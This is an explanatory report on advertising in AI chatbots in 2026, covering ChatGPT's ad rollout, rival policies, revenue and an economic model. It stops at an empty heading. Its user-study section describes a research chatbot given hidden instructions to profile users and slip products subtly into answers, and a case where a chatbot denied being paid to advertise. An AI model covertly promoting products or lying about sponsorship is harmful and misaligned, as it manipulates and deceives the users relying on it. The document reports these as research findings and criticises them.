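# Advertising in AI Chatbots: Weighing Revenue Against User Wellbeing

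## How do ads reach users of AI chatbots?

Advertising in AI chatbots means placing paid messages in or around a chatbot's answers. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a program that answers questions and does tasks in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a system that learned to write from large amounts of text. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began showing ads to some users in the United States in February 2026 and offered them in 89 countries by late October. Microsoft and Google also run ads beside AI-written answers, while Anthropic keeps its assistant, Claude, free of ads. Ads help pay for free use, but they also mean that the company answering a user's question takes money from advertisers who want that user to buy something.

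A separated ad is a labelled ad outside the text of a chatbot's answer, so a user can ignore it and still have the answer. OpenAI illustrated its plans for such ads with a mock-up in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), its announcement of 16 January. In the mock-up, a user planning a dinner party asks ChatGPT for simple Mexican recipes. ChatGPT writes out the recipes, and below them is a box, labelled as sponsored, with a bottle of hot sauce from a grocery company.

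An embedded ad, or native ad, is part of the chatbot's answer, with or without a label. For example, a grocer might pay for a recipe to name its brand of hot sauce. Users can't skip this kind of ad as easily as a separate one, and they have no unsponsored recipe to compare it with. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) reviewed the public documentation of the main assistants in May 2026 and found that the major ad systems kept a visible boundary between ads and answers. They knew of no working product whose operator had disclosed an open auction for space inside generated text, although academics have designed several such auctions. This review would miss anything a company chose not to document.

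The grocer pays in one of two main ways. Under cost per mille (CPM), it pays for every thousand views of the ad, whether or not anyone clicks. Under cost per click (CPC), it pays only when someone clicks. OpenAI at first charged only for views, and added payment per click on 5 May with *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). In *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, its guide for advertisers, the company recommends a starting bid of at most $3 to $5 per click. An auction among eligible advertisers decides whose ad appears. Suppose the charge is $4 per click. If one viewer in a hundred clicks, a thousand views bring in $40. If one in five hundred clicks, they bring in $8.

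How advertisers pay affects users because it changes the operator's incentives. Payment per view gives the operator a reason to raise the ad load, the number of ads a user sees for a given amount of use. Payment per click encourages it to show ads that people will act on, and so to reach them when they are making a choice. OpenAI told advertisers in May that its users are often comparing options or deciding what to do next. By the end of August, most campaigns bid for clicks or for later outcomes such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Under all of these methods, the price doesn't depend on whether the user is later happy with the purchase.

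### Whose gain, and what kind

Several different goods are at stake in the dinner-party exchange. Business value is the ad income, subscriptions and returning users that the operator gains from the assistant. Emotional value is what the user gets from the exchange beyond its practical result, such as ease, comfort and the sense of being helped. Wellbeing is broader and takes longer to show. It covers how the user's life goes after the chat, including health, money and relationships. Trust is the user's readiness to rely on an answer without checking it. Non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm, as distinct from the duty to do good.

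An ad often benefits the user, the advertiser and the chatbot company at once. If a host has no hot sauce, for example, a grocer's ad saves them a search, the grocer makes a sale, and OpenAI earns a few dollars.

OpenAI's mock-up for the February launch shows an ad for an enchilada kit under a chat about planning a potluck. Suppose the host has mentioned that money is tight, and the kit costs more than the tortillas, cheese and chillies would. The host clicks and buys it, relieved to have dinner settled. The purchase increases both business value and emotional value but leaves the host slightly worse off financially. In a survey at the end of the chat, the host would probably report being satisfied.

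Or suppose the advertised kit contains nuts and one guest is allergic to them. Most hosts who see the ad won't be harmed, and some will be grateful for it. Non-maleficence still requires considering whether the ad could harm this host and this guest, and a gain in average satisfaction doesn't settle that.

Users' trust in an assistant may not match how much trust it deserves. A host who sees an ad for an enchilada kit may wonder whether the assistant suggested enchiladas because someone sells the kits, and may then rely on it less, even if the suspicion is false. If the ad is embedded in the answer and the host doesn't notice it, the host's trust stays high even though the assistant deserves it less. Steady trust is therefore reassuring only when users can see whether ads are influencing the answers.

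Ads create a conflict of interest when the best answer for the user is not the one that earns the operator the most. For example, the best reply to someone hosting a dinner on a budget may be that they already have enough food at home, which leaves little to sell. But the operator also has a business reason to give that answer, because it wants the host to come back next week and perhaps take out a subscription.

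### ChatGPT's ads in 2026

In January, OpenAI brought ChatGPT Go, an $8-a-month subscription, to the United States and announced that ads would appear on both Go and the free plan. It began testing the ads with logged-in adults on 9 February, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a post it updated as the ads spread. In late March, it announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By 11 August, it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

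ChatGPT ads reached continental Europe in the last week of August, on the schedule reported in Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation*, put the number of European countries at 31. On 21 October, OpenAI added 26 countries around the world, bringing the total to 89, and reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. ChatGPT then had more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

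To grow that much, OpenAI had to let more businesses buy ads. It first sold directly to a small group of advertisers, then let in large agency groups, including WPP and Publicis. In May it opened a trial version of Ads Manager, a website where a business of any size can set a budget, upload an ad and start a campaign without talking to anyone. By the end of August, ad income had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, and small and medium-sized firms made up a significant share of the business.

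The ads have also grown larger. A standard ad has the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link. In May OpenAI began a small test of a version with a larger picture and an optional button such as "shop now" or "book now", according to Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT*. Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* that by the end of October OpenAI was rolling out a card that takes up more of the conversation's width on desktop screens and had opened ads with several images to all advertisers.

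In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual ad that fills the wait while ChatGPT makes a picture. The user sees several images from one advertiser, with a label, and the ad disappears when the picture is finished. OpenAI planned to start in the United States with an initial group of advertisers, and the format seemed to be live by 10 November, according to Schwartz's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026). This is still a separated ad, but the grocery box below the recipes is easier to overlook, because someone waiting for a picture has nothing else in the chat to look at.

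OpenAI also wants users to be able to talk to advertisers. In January it described a traveller who sees an ad for holiday cottages and asks it questions before booking. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that a company called Smartly was helping to build a conversational ad format, and noted that such an ad mimics the interface people came to ChatGPT to use. OpenAI's rules forbid ads that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice so closely that users could mistake them for part of the product. A chat with an advertiser inside ChatGPT could break this rule more easily than the boxed ad under the recipes.

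### Other companies' choices

Google has moved almost as fast as OpenAI, mostly by placing ads in its search engine's AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries shown with search results, and AI Mode, a conversational version of search. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in late October Google extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada, and introduced ads in the United States that appear when a user asks a follow-up question. The Gemini app, Google's counterpart to ChatGPT, may be next. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reported on 5 December that a job advertisement from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, revealed a plan for ads in the app that draw on users' conversations. The job advertisement is good evidence of the plan but gives little indication of when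 the ads will appear.

For the other companies the best evidence is the survey by Qiu and Mei, so the table gives their position as of May 2026.

| Assistant or search feature | Paid ads near the answer? | Form | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Below the answer, or during image generation | November 2026 |
| Google AI Mode | Yes | Labelled listings alongside the results | October 2026 |
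| Google AI Overviews | Yes | Above, below or, in some markets, within the summary | May 2026 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Below the answer | May 2026 |
| Gemini app | Planned | Ads that draw on the conversation | December 2026 |
| Meta AI | None disclosed | Chats may inform ads on Meta's other services | May 2026 |
| Perplexity | No | Unpaid product cards with a way to buy | May 2026 |
| Claude | No | Public commitment to stay ad-free | May 2026 |

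Ads in Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, work most like ChatGPT's, but Microsoft introduces each ad with an "ad voice", a passage explaining how the ad relates to the conversation. It chooses the ad based on the whole conversation in a session. Below the recipes, for example, Copilot might write that the host will need hot sauce. This could help users understand why the ad is there, but it also connects the answer to the product in prose, whereas ChatGPT only puts the ad in a box.

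Meta can use chatbot conversations for advertising without showing ads in the chat. The company has disclosed no paid placement inside its assistant, but says it may use people's exchanges with its AI to personalise the ads they see across its platforms. Someone who asks Meta AI for recipes could get an answer without ads, then see a grocer's ad on Instagram that evening.

Perplexity, an AI search company, shows product cards and lets users in the United States buy from them directly. An algorithm ranks the products, and the company states that advertisers cannot pay to appear among them. A user in a hurry may mistake these cards for ads, which differ only in that an advertiser pays for the position. Anthropic makes the broadest commitment, ruling out sponsored links next to conversations with Claude, advertisers' influence on Claude's answers, and product placements that the user did not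 ask for. It has promoted this policy in Super Bowl commercials that contrast Claude with ad-supported rivals.

Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of paid ads inside Grok, DeepSeek or Mistral's Le Chat.

### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI sets out its rules in the January announcement, in *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, and in *Ad policies* (2026), a document for advertisers. It has revised *Ad policies* seven times since March, most recently on 20 November. The first rule, answer independence, is that ads do not influence the assistant's answers. According to the help page, ads run on systems separate from the chat model, and advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter a response. By default, ChatGPT cannot see the ad on the user's screen. A user who wants its opinion of the advertised product has to choose "Ask ChatGPT" from a menu on the ad, which copies the ad into the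 chat.

ChatGPT's ad system uses information from the conversation to choose ads, but no information passes from the ad to the answer. The system draws on the topic and intent of the current chat, the user's general location and language, and hints from advertisers about which kinds of conversation suit them. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, saved memories, earlier reactions to ads and ChatGPT's own replies. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* gives the example of a free user who asks for help choosing a mattress and may see an ad next to the answer because of that request. Users who turn personalisation off can still see ads that fit the current chat. OpenAI launched ads without personalisation in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

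OpenAI also says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts user trust and experience above revenue. These are statements of intent, and users cannot check them from what they see on the screen.

ChatGPT may show ads on the Free and Go plans, but not on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu plans, or in Temporary Chats, which do not affect its memory. OpenAI also shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to someone under 18, based on the user's stated age and a prediction from signals such as the account's age, usual hours of use and general conversation topics. This rule applies only to accounts, and the help page now also describes ads for people who are not logged in. OpenAI says these ads will be suitable for all audiences. A fourteen-year-old who uses ChatGPT without logging in may therefore see an ad, though not one for mature content.

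The rule on sensitive topics has changed most. In January OpenAI said that ads would not be eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics. In April it ended its default block on ads near medical, legal and financial advice. Search Engine Journal compared this change with the launch announcement in August. OpenAI now considers the subject of a conversation, whether that subject is central, and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. It keeps ads away from signs of unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, sensitive health conditions, serious mental distress, and personal vulnerability such as grief, loneliness, unstable housing or serious financial hardship. It also excludes ads near political advocacy, gambling, requests to promote alcohol, and many kinds of violent, sexual and illegal content.

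Under this interpretation, a request for low-salt recipes could carry an ad, but not if the user begins by mentioning their father's heart attack last week. The distinction depends heavily on what people choose to mention. Someone in serious debt who asks only for cheap recipes gives the system little indication of the debt.

OpenAI has also allowed more kinds of advertisers over the same period. The early categories were mostly household goods, travel, local services, entertainment and education. In the United States, approved advertisers may now also promote health insurance, dental services, credit cards, mortgages and personal loans, and licensed lawyers may advertise. OpenAI still forbids ads for debt settlement and credit repair. Because of this expansion and the April change, a general question about choosing a credit card can now lead to an ad for one, which the January wording seemed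 to exclude.

OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. They do not get chats, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations or IP addresses. If a user writes to an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only those messages. Advertisers can, however, install tools on their own websites that report purchases and sign-ups to OpenAI for measurement, and they can tag an ad's link to identify visitors who come from ChatGPT. A grocer that aims an ad at chats about Mexican cooking can then make a fair guess at what a new visitor had been asking about, but it cannot be sure, because an advertiser's hints do not guarantee placement in any particular kind of conversation.

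Users on the Free plan can also turn off ads without paying. A setting called "Reduce message limits" removes ads in exchange for fewer messages a day and the loss of some tools, such as image generation and deep research, which compiles long reports. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month and see ads, cannot use this setting. To avoid ads, they must either upgrade to a more expensive plan or return to the Free plan and use the setting there. When Free users who have turned off ads run out of messages, ChatGPT may show a banner offering to upgrade their plan or turn ads back on.

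## What do companies and users gain from ads?

ChatGPT's ad revenue has grown quickly from a small base. It was running at $100 million a year in March 2026 and $1 billion by the end of August, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. OpenAI's chief financial officer said the rate was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

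These are annualised run rates, which OpenAI calculates by projecting its ad income over a recent period to a full year. A rate of $3 billion means about $250 million a month, and it may fall after the holidays because advertisers spend heavily around Cyber Monday. Income for 2026 will be much lower. In April, OpenAI expected to make $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. Even if the ads had earned at August's rate from the day they launched, at $2 billion a year from September to November, and at $3 billion a year throughout December, the total would be only about $1.3 billion.

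Ads also bring in only roughly 6% of OpenAI's total annualised revenue, which was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The company is on course to burn through $45 billion in cash this year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, put its operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion, which is 18 times what ads would earn in three months at the December rate. But total revenue had barely moved in two months, while ad income was rising fast. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, so it has good reason to look to ads for growth, and some of that growth may come from showing users more ads.

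Ads earn OpenAI very little per user. On 2 December, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), out of more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Ad revenue of $3 billion a year is less than $3 for each of the 1.1 billion who don't pay, whereas a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. The average could rise considerably, because ads reached many countries only in the autumn and OpenAI started by showing few of them. In March, about 85% of Free and Go users were eligible for ads but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Pilot Hits $100M Annualized Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026).

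### What advertisers get

The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to over 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Many may only be trying the ads out, and the evidence on what they get for their money is mostly discouraging.

Online shops earned $0.89 per visit from ChatGPT ads and $2.45 per visit from Google search ads, according to *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026). To get the same return per dollar as from Google, a shop should pay only about $0.26 for a ChatGPT click. One advertiser whose costs Rijo knew was paying $1.72. At that price, a typical click would cost a shop nearly twice what it brought in, before the cost of the goods. *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* (Southern, 2026), which covers American traffic, reports that most advertisers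 made no sales from ChatGPT ad visits.

OpenAI has shared better results, though it chose which ones to share. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI* describes an online shop that made $3 in sales for every $1 it spent on ads over 28 days, and a technology company that got more than 80% of its ChatGPT ad traffic from new customers. The second case also suggests a benefit to users, who may have found a supplier they didn't know about.

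Advertisers have had trouble telling whether their results are good. *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* (MediaPost, 2026) reported that in August many advertising agencies were not seeing the performance they had expected. In September advertisers were paying from $3 to $22 a click, and OpenAI had published no benchmarks to explain the gap, according to *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). Osmundson's November article, *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast* (2026), advises judging the ads by sales and serious enquiries, because cheap clicks and comparisons with Google can mislead. Someone who asks ChatGPT how firm a mattress should be may be weeks from buying one, while someone who searches Google for a mattress by name may be ready to buy.

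Few people click on ads in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S.* (Southern, 2026) reports that the click rate was above 1% in four countries but not in the United States, based on panel data from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic. If one view in a hundred led to a click and advertisers paid $1.72 per click, OpenAI would earn about $17 from a thousand views.

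Sales are a rough sign of whether users found something they wanted, so these weak results also suggest that the ads aren't yet very useful to the people who see them. But a user can learn something from an ad without buying, and a host who buys an overpriced enchilada kit still counts as a success for the advertiser.

### The access argument

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they widen access. In its August statement, OpenAI said an ad-supported free plan helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week.

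A stronger version of this argument is that ads could give people who can't pay a better assistant, with advertisers covering the cost. Every answer uses computing power, and better answers usually use more. More than nine in ten ChatGPT users pay nothing, and for many of them even $8 a month would be a real sacrifice. A company that earns money only from subscriptions loses money on each free user, and a good free plan gives paying customers a reason to cancel, so the company has a strong reason to keep the free plan poor. With ads, free users bring in money, and they may bring in more if the answers are good enough to draw them into long, detailed conversations.

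ChatGPT's settings give this argument some support. Free users who turn off ads get a more limited service, so the ads appear to pay for something of value. But OpenAI decides how big that difference is, and it need not match what the ads earn. ChatGPT also had a free plan for more than three years before it had ads, with help from investors' money. Investors may not keep funding it forever. Forlini notes that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, although a source said that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. For now, the access argument is more about what free users will get in future than about whether the free plan can continue today.

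### Ads as a nuisance

Economists have long treated ads as an annoyance that audiences accept instead of paying money. Simon Anderson and Stephen Coate's 2005 analysis of broadcasting is the standard example. Each extra ad brings a television station more revenue per viewer but drives some viewers away.

Suppose a station has 100 viewers. Each ad earns 10 cents from every viewer who stays, and each ad drives 10 viewers away. One ad leaves 90 viewers and earns $9. Five ads leave 50 viewers and earn $25, and a sixth would lower the total to $24. The station therefore shows five ads, even though they drive away half its audience.

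Ads in chatbots differ from ads on television in two ways. They can make the answers themselves less useful, whereas an ad break interrupts a film without changing it. Better answers can also make the ads beside them more valuable, because a richer conversation reveals more about what the user wants. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) includes both effects in its model of a company that sells subscriptions and ads together.

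### How the model works

The model has one company and a large population of users. The users differ in a single respect, their type, written θ (theta), which is the value they place on a unit of quality. In the main version, users are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The company offers a menu of plans, and each plan has three features:

- Response quality, q, covers how capable the model is, how long it reasons and how many messages the user gets. It costs the company q²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last.
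- Ad intensity, α (alpha), runs from 0 for no ads to 1 for the maximum.
- The subscription price is T.

Ads reduce effective quality, which is the quality users actually experience. It equals q(1 − δα), where δ (delta) is the share of quality that a full load of ads destroys. If δ is 0.6, a fully advertised plan with a quality of 10 is only as useful as an ad-free plan with a quality of 4. Ji and colleagues give two reasons for the loss. Sponsorship may bias the answer or make users doubt it, and users may withhold details the assistant needs, as some say in surveys they would.

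A user's net benefit is θ × effective quality − T. Each user picks the plan with the highest net benefit, or leaves and gets zero.

The company earns money from subscriptions and ads. Ad income per user is λqα + r(α − α²/2), where α is ad intensity and q is answer quality. The r term is income that doesn't depend on answer quality, and each increase in ad intensity adds less of it. The λ (lambda) term is the extra income ads earn when answers are better.

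The company knows the distribution of user types but not each user's type, so it can't charge each user the most they would pay. A keen user can switch to a cheaper plan, so the premium price must leave that user at least as well off as the cheaper plan would. If the company improves a cheap plan, it therefore has to pay for more computing and also lower its premium price.

Without ads, the company profits most by giving a user of type θ a quality of 2θ − 1 and giving the lower half of users nothing. To serve the lower half, it would have to reduce its premium prices, and it would lose more from that than it earned from their subscriptions.

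Ads make some of the lower half of users worth serving. The best menu has up to four groups, whose sizes depend on δ, λ and r. In one of the paper's illustrations, with δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.15, the bottom 25% of users still get no useful service. The next 42% get useful service with the maximum ad load, the next 18% see some ads, and the top 15% have an ad-free plan with the same quality as before.

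This result depends on λ. If λ were zero, ads would still make money, but the company would earn no more from a good free plan than from a bad one, and the lower half would still get nothing useful. The access argument therefore holds only if better answers raise ad income; it isn't enough for ads to be profitable. Google and Microsoft both use the content of conversations to choose ads, which makes this condition plausible, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the practice doesn't prove it.

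### Who gains and who loses

Ads on other people's plans can make an ad-free subscriber worse off. In an example with invented numbers, four users value a unit of effective quality at $1, $2, $3 and $4 a month.

| User | Value per unit | Before ads | After ads | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $1 | No plan | Free plan: 1 unit, $0 | $0 → $1 |
| Bo | $2 | Middle plan: 5 units, $10 | Free plan: 1 unit, $0 | $0 → $2 |
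| Cal | $3 | Middle plan: 5 units, $10 | Middle plan with ads: 4 units, $9 | $5 → $3 |
| Dee | $4 | Premium plan: 10 units, $30 | Premium plan: 10 units, $33 | $10 → $7 |

Before ads, the company charges $10 for the middle plan, the most that Bo will pay. Cal would have paid $15, so he comes out $5 ahead. Dee values the premium plan at $40, but the middle plan would leave her $10 ahead, so the company can't charge her more than $30.

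The company then adds a free plan with two units of quality, but ads remove one of them. Ana, who had no plan, gains a little. Bo switches to the free plan because it leaves him $2 ahead instead of breaking even.

The company also puts ads on the middle plan, which cuts the plan's effective quality from five units to four. With Bo gone, the company can set the plan's price for Cal alone. Cal values the free plan at $3 and the middle plan at $12, so he will pay up to $9 for the middle plan. Dee gets the same service as before, but the middle plan would now be worth only $7 more to her than its price, so the company raises the price of her plan to $33.

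The users' total net benefit falls from $15 to $13. Subscription income also falls, from $50 to $42, so the company gains only if ads and any savings on computing are together worth more than $8.

The full model produces the same pattern, which Ji and colleagues call utility polarisation. Users with partly advertised or ad-free plans always lose, while at least some of those with fully advertised plans gain. Most of those who gain pay a small subscription as well as seeing ads, as ChatGPT Go subscribers do. In the illustration above, 42% of users gain, a third lose, and the rest get no net benefit with or without ads. A user of type 0.9, who never sees an ad, pays about 7% more for an identical plan. The paper's formulas imply that total consumer surplus, or users' combined net benefit, falls by about 17%. Social welfare, which the paper defines as consumer surplus plus the company's profit,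 still rises.

The model therefore supports the claim that ads can bring useful service to people who would otherwise have none, but it does not show that ads leave subscribers who avoid them unaffected.

### Limits on ads

Since ads have both effects, a limit on them can help or harm users depending on how tight it is. Ji and colleagues study a cap on ad intensity and let the company change its quality and prices in response. In their main example, a full load of ads reduces quality by 90%. Consumer surplus is higher with a moderate cap of 0.78 (about 0.049) than with a complete ban (about 0.042) or no cap (about 0.032).

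At first, tightening the cap on ads makes cheap plans more useful, because ads spoil less of each answer. Premium users then have a better plan to switch to, so the company has to offer them a better deal to keep them. But the company also earns less from improving its cheap plans, so it lowers their quality. If the cap gets much tighter, most of the lower half of users lose useful service. Some strict caps are even worse for consumers than a ban, because they remove most of the service that ads paid for while leaving ads on the middle plans.

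A moderate cap doesn't always help. If ads do less damage and some users still have no useful service, tightening the cap slightly from its maximum makes consumers worse off overall. This happens in the earlier illustration, where ads destroy 60% of quality. A complete ban would raise total consumer surplus in that case, but it would do so by taking useful service away from a quarter of users and giving more to those above them. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the people at the bottom matter, which can't be settled by adding up everyone's net benefit.

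Turning the model's cap into a rule would also be hard, because ad intensity in the model stands for the amount of commercial interference, which may not match the number of ads. Five ad boxes below a recipe might do less damage than one product worked into it, yet a regulator who counted ads would treat the boxes as five times worse. Unlike a cap, rules that keep ads separate from answers reduce the damage that a given amount of advertising does.

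### If computing gets cheaper

In the model, ads remain even when computing gets cheaper. People with fully advertised plans see as many ads as before, but they get better answers, which make the ads more valuable. More people also get ad-free plans. Nobody gets lower quality or more ads, and both users and the company end up at least as well off as before.

For this reason, the company's ad income can rise even as the average user sees fewer ads. In one numerical example, halving the cost of computing raises total ad income by about 3.6%. Cheaper AI therefore doesn't necessarily shrink the advertising business, and an operator that describes ads as a way to cover its computing costs may keep showing them after those costs fall.

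Ad-free plans can also disappear. The main version of the model has them only because the keenest users lose more from a full load of ads than the company could earn by showing it to them (δ > λ + r). If ads become profitable enough, even these users see some. In a version with three groups of users, very high ad returns lead the company to put everyone on the same free plan with a full load of ads.

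### Where the model may go wrong

The company in the model is a monopolist, whereas ChatGPT competes with Gemini, Claude and others. If OpenAI raised the price of its ad-free plans, some subscribers would leave, so competition should limit how much ad-free subscribers lose. It might also limit the ads shown to free users, if they could easily move to an assistant with fewer of them. Ji and colleagues partly checked the effect of competition. They still found that more profitable ads lower the price of plans with some ads and raise the price of ad-free ones, but their check couldn't show how rivals would set their prices.

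Another assumption of the model is that the company would stay in business without ads. If subscriptions couldn't cover the cost of data centres, the alternative to ads might be a much smaller service or none at all, and premium users' losses would have to be measured against that. OpenAI's large deficit makes this a serious possibility, although ads at their present scale would do little to prevent it.

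A more serious problem is that users in the model know how good each plan is, including how much damage the ads do. This protects them, because they will pay less or leave if ads spoil the answers, so the company has a reason to limit harmful ads. Real users may not notice that a sponsor has influenced a recommendation, and they often can't judge an answer about a mortgage or a rash even afterwards. The company would then lose little by adding more harmful ads, and Ana might stay with a free plan that was worth nothing to her.

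The model also measures need by willingness to pay, so a student who relies on ChatGPT for all her tutoring but has no money counts as placing little value on quality. This understates what she gains from a better free plan, which makes the case for access stronger than it appears in the model, but it also understates what she loses from bad answers by the same amount.

Finally, ads in the model affect users only by lowering the quality of their answers. They can't help anyone find a good product, so the model leaves out the most ordinary benefit of advertising. They also can't leave anyone worse off than having no chatbot, because a user can always stop using it and get a payoff of zero. In reality, a person who takes out a bad loan after clicking an ad, or serves a guest a kit that contains nuts, can end up well below zero. A cap that looked right for consumers in the model could still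 allow too many harmful ads, and a cap that counted every ad equally would do little to limit those ads in particular.

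## Do ads lower users' trust and enjoyment?

Most Americans say ads would make them trust AI answers less. In experiments, though, people who use a chatbot with ads often rate it as highly as people who use one without, partly because many don't realise they are seeing ads. Ji and colleagues' model doesn't allow for this.

### A chatbot with ads in its answers

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), published in 2025 as *Ads That Talk Back*, reports an experiment with 179 Americans. The researchers built a website that looked like ChatGPT and ran it on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5. Participants used a version with no ads, unlabelled embedded ads, or labelled embedded ads. With two models and three versions, there were six groups of about 30 people.

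The system sorted each user request into one of 576 topics and, in place of a real auction, randomly picked one of ten products for that topic. It also had the model profile the user's age, occupation, interests and personality from their chats. The model then got hidden instructions to appeal to the user, mention the product subtly and favourably when it was relevant, add a link where possible, and tailor the promotion to the profile. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) gives the example of a diet and exercise plan that recommended a particular calorie-counting app.

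The label was a blue link reading "Sponsored" at the bottom right of each response that contained an ad. Clicking it opened a window that listed the advertised products and showed the user's profile.

Tang and colleagues told participants that they were testing the chatbot's personality. Each participant did three set tasks, such as planning a weekend away or drafting a cover letter, then chose a fourth and used the chatbot freely for three minutes. The session took about half an hour. The chatbot promoted products an average of almost eight times per conversation.

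Between 67% and 88% of participants in the ad groups noticed products or brands in the answers, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One saw Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of the participants shown the label didn't notice it, and no more than four clicked on it.

Participants rated GPT-4o as more helpful and more credible with ads than without them, even when the ads were labeled. The version with hidden ads got the highest scores of all six groups for helpfulness, credibility, relevance and convincingness.

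One reason is that some participants mistook the ad links for references, and one thought the chatbot was drawing on credible sources. A named app with a link is also easier to act on than general advice about counting calories.

However, the higher ratings may come partly from personalisation rather than the ads. The model with ads had instructions to appeal to the user and personalise its answers, while the model without ads had only a one-line instruction to be a helpful assistant. A chatbot that personalised its answers without advertising anything might have scored higher still.

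GPT-4o scored lower with labelled ads than with hidden ones on every scale. About half of the people in the labelled groups missed the label, so these averages probably understate the label's effect on those who saw it. But when Tang and colleagues asked participants directly whether they trusted the chatbot, about two-thirds said yes, with no significant difference between the six groups (p = 0.64).

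This doesn't establish that ads leave trust unchanged, because the test sorted 179 people's answers into many small categories and could easily have missed a real difference. Holtz (2026) raised the same concern about the experiment's null results in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, presented at a US Federal Trade Commission conference. He also asked whether an experiment on sponsored search results would have turned out the same way. If so, the problem would be less specific to chatbots. Holtz disclosed that he is a paid, part-time visiting researcher at OpenAI, but his point about the sample size holds regardless.

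The groups differed most clearly in how they felt about the products. People who got hidden ads from GPT-4o liked the products most, while people who got hidden ads from GPT-3.5 liked the products least. One participant described GPT-3.5 as "more of a salesperson". Both models are now well out of date, and the gap between them suggests newer models, which write better, would also be better at making an ad sound like advice.

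### When users find out

Tang and colleagues brought up advertising only after collecting the ratings, and participants then became much more critical. When asked about the benefits and drawbacks of ads in chatbots, 53 participants mentioned worse answers, 39 mentioned biased answers and 26 mentioned manipulation. Some who had noticed the label said they felt angry and tricked. The researchers also asked participants who had seen no ads, so these responses partly reflect what people think of the idea of chatbot ads.

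How much the ads annoyed people depended on the task. In the ad groups, 34 participants found the ads inconvenient when writing. One participant's cover letter for a teaching job included a sentence praising the design tool Canva for creating classroom materials. Another participant didn't want product links in a cover letter but found them useful when asking how to clean a bathroom.

About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising, several times as many as clicked on the label. Most of those who asked wanted an answer without ads, and one asked it to remove the part about Nike. GPT-4o detected users' frustration and put their requests ahead of the ads, but GPT-3.5 had trouble leaving the ads out.

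One participant asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise. It said no, and the participant later complained that it had lied. The ads were simulated, so nobody had paid for them, but a commercial chatbot that gave this answer while showing paid ads would be deceiving its user.

Asking ChatGPT about an ad may not help, because by default the assistant can't see it. Users have to find the ad's menu or the settings page instead. Tang and colleagues found that their participants rarely used such controls, and they recommend building ad and privacy controls into the conversation.

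### A small loss of quality

Ad instructions also slightly lowered a model's scores on four of six standard tests. Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, with and without the instructions. Its score fell from 64.6% to 62.2% on MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, and from 30.8% to 28.2% on a coding test. It fell by less than one point on two mathematics tests and rose by less than one point on tests of reading comprehension and advanced science. Users would be unlikely to notice changes this small, and some may be due to chance.

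Ads had a larger effect on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored by an LLM judge, a language model that rates responses in place of people. The judge, GPT-4o, gave the version with ads lower scores in every category, but the human participants had preferred GPT-4o with ads. The two comparisons used different models and tasks, and the benchmark version didn't personalise its ads. Still, an operator relying on only one kind of rating could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

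### Ads in other positions

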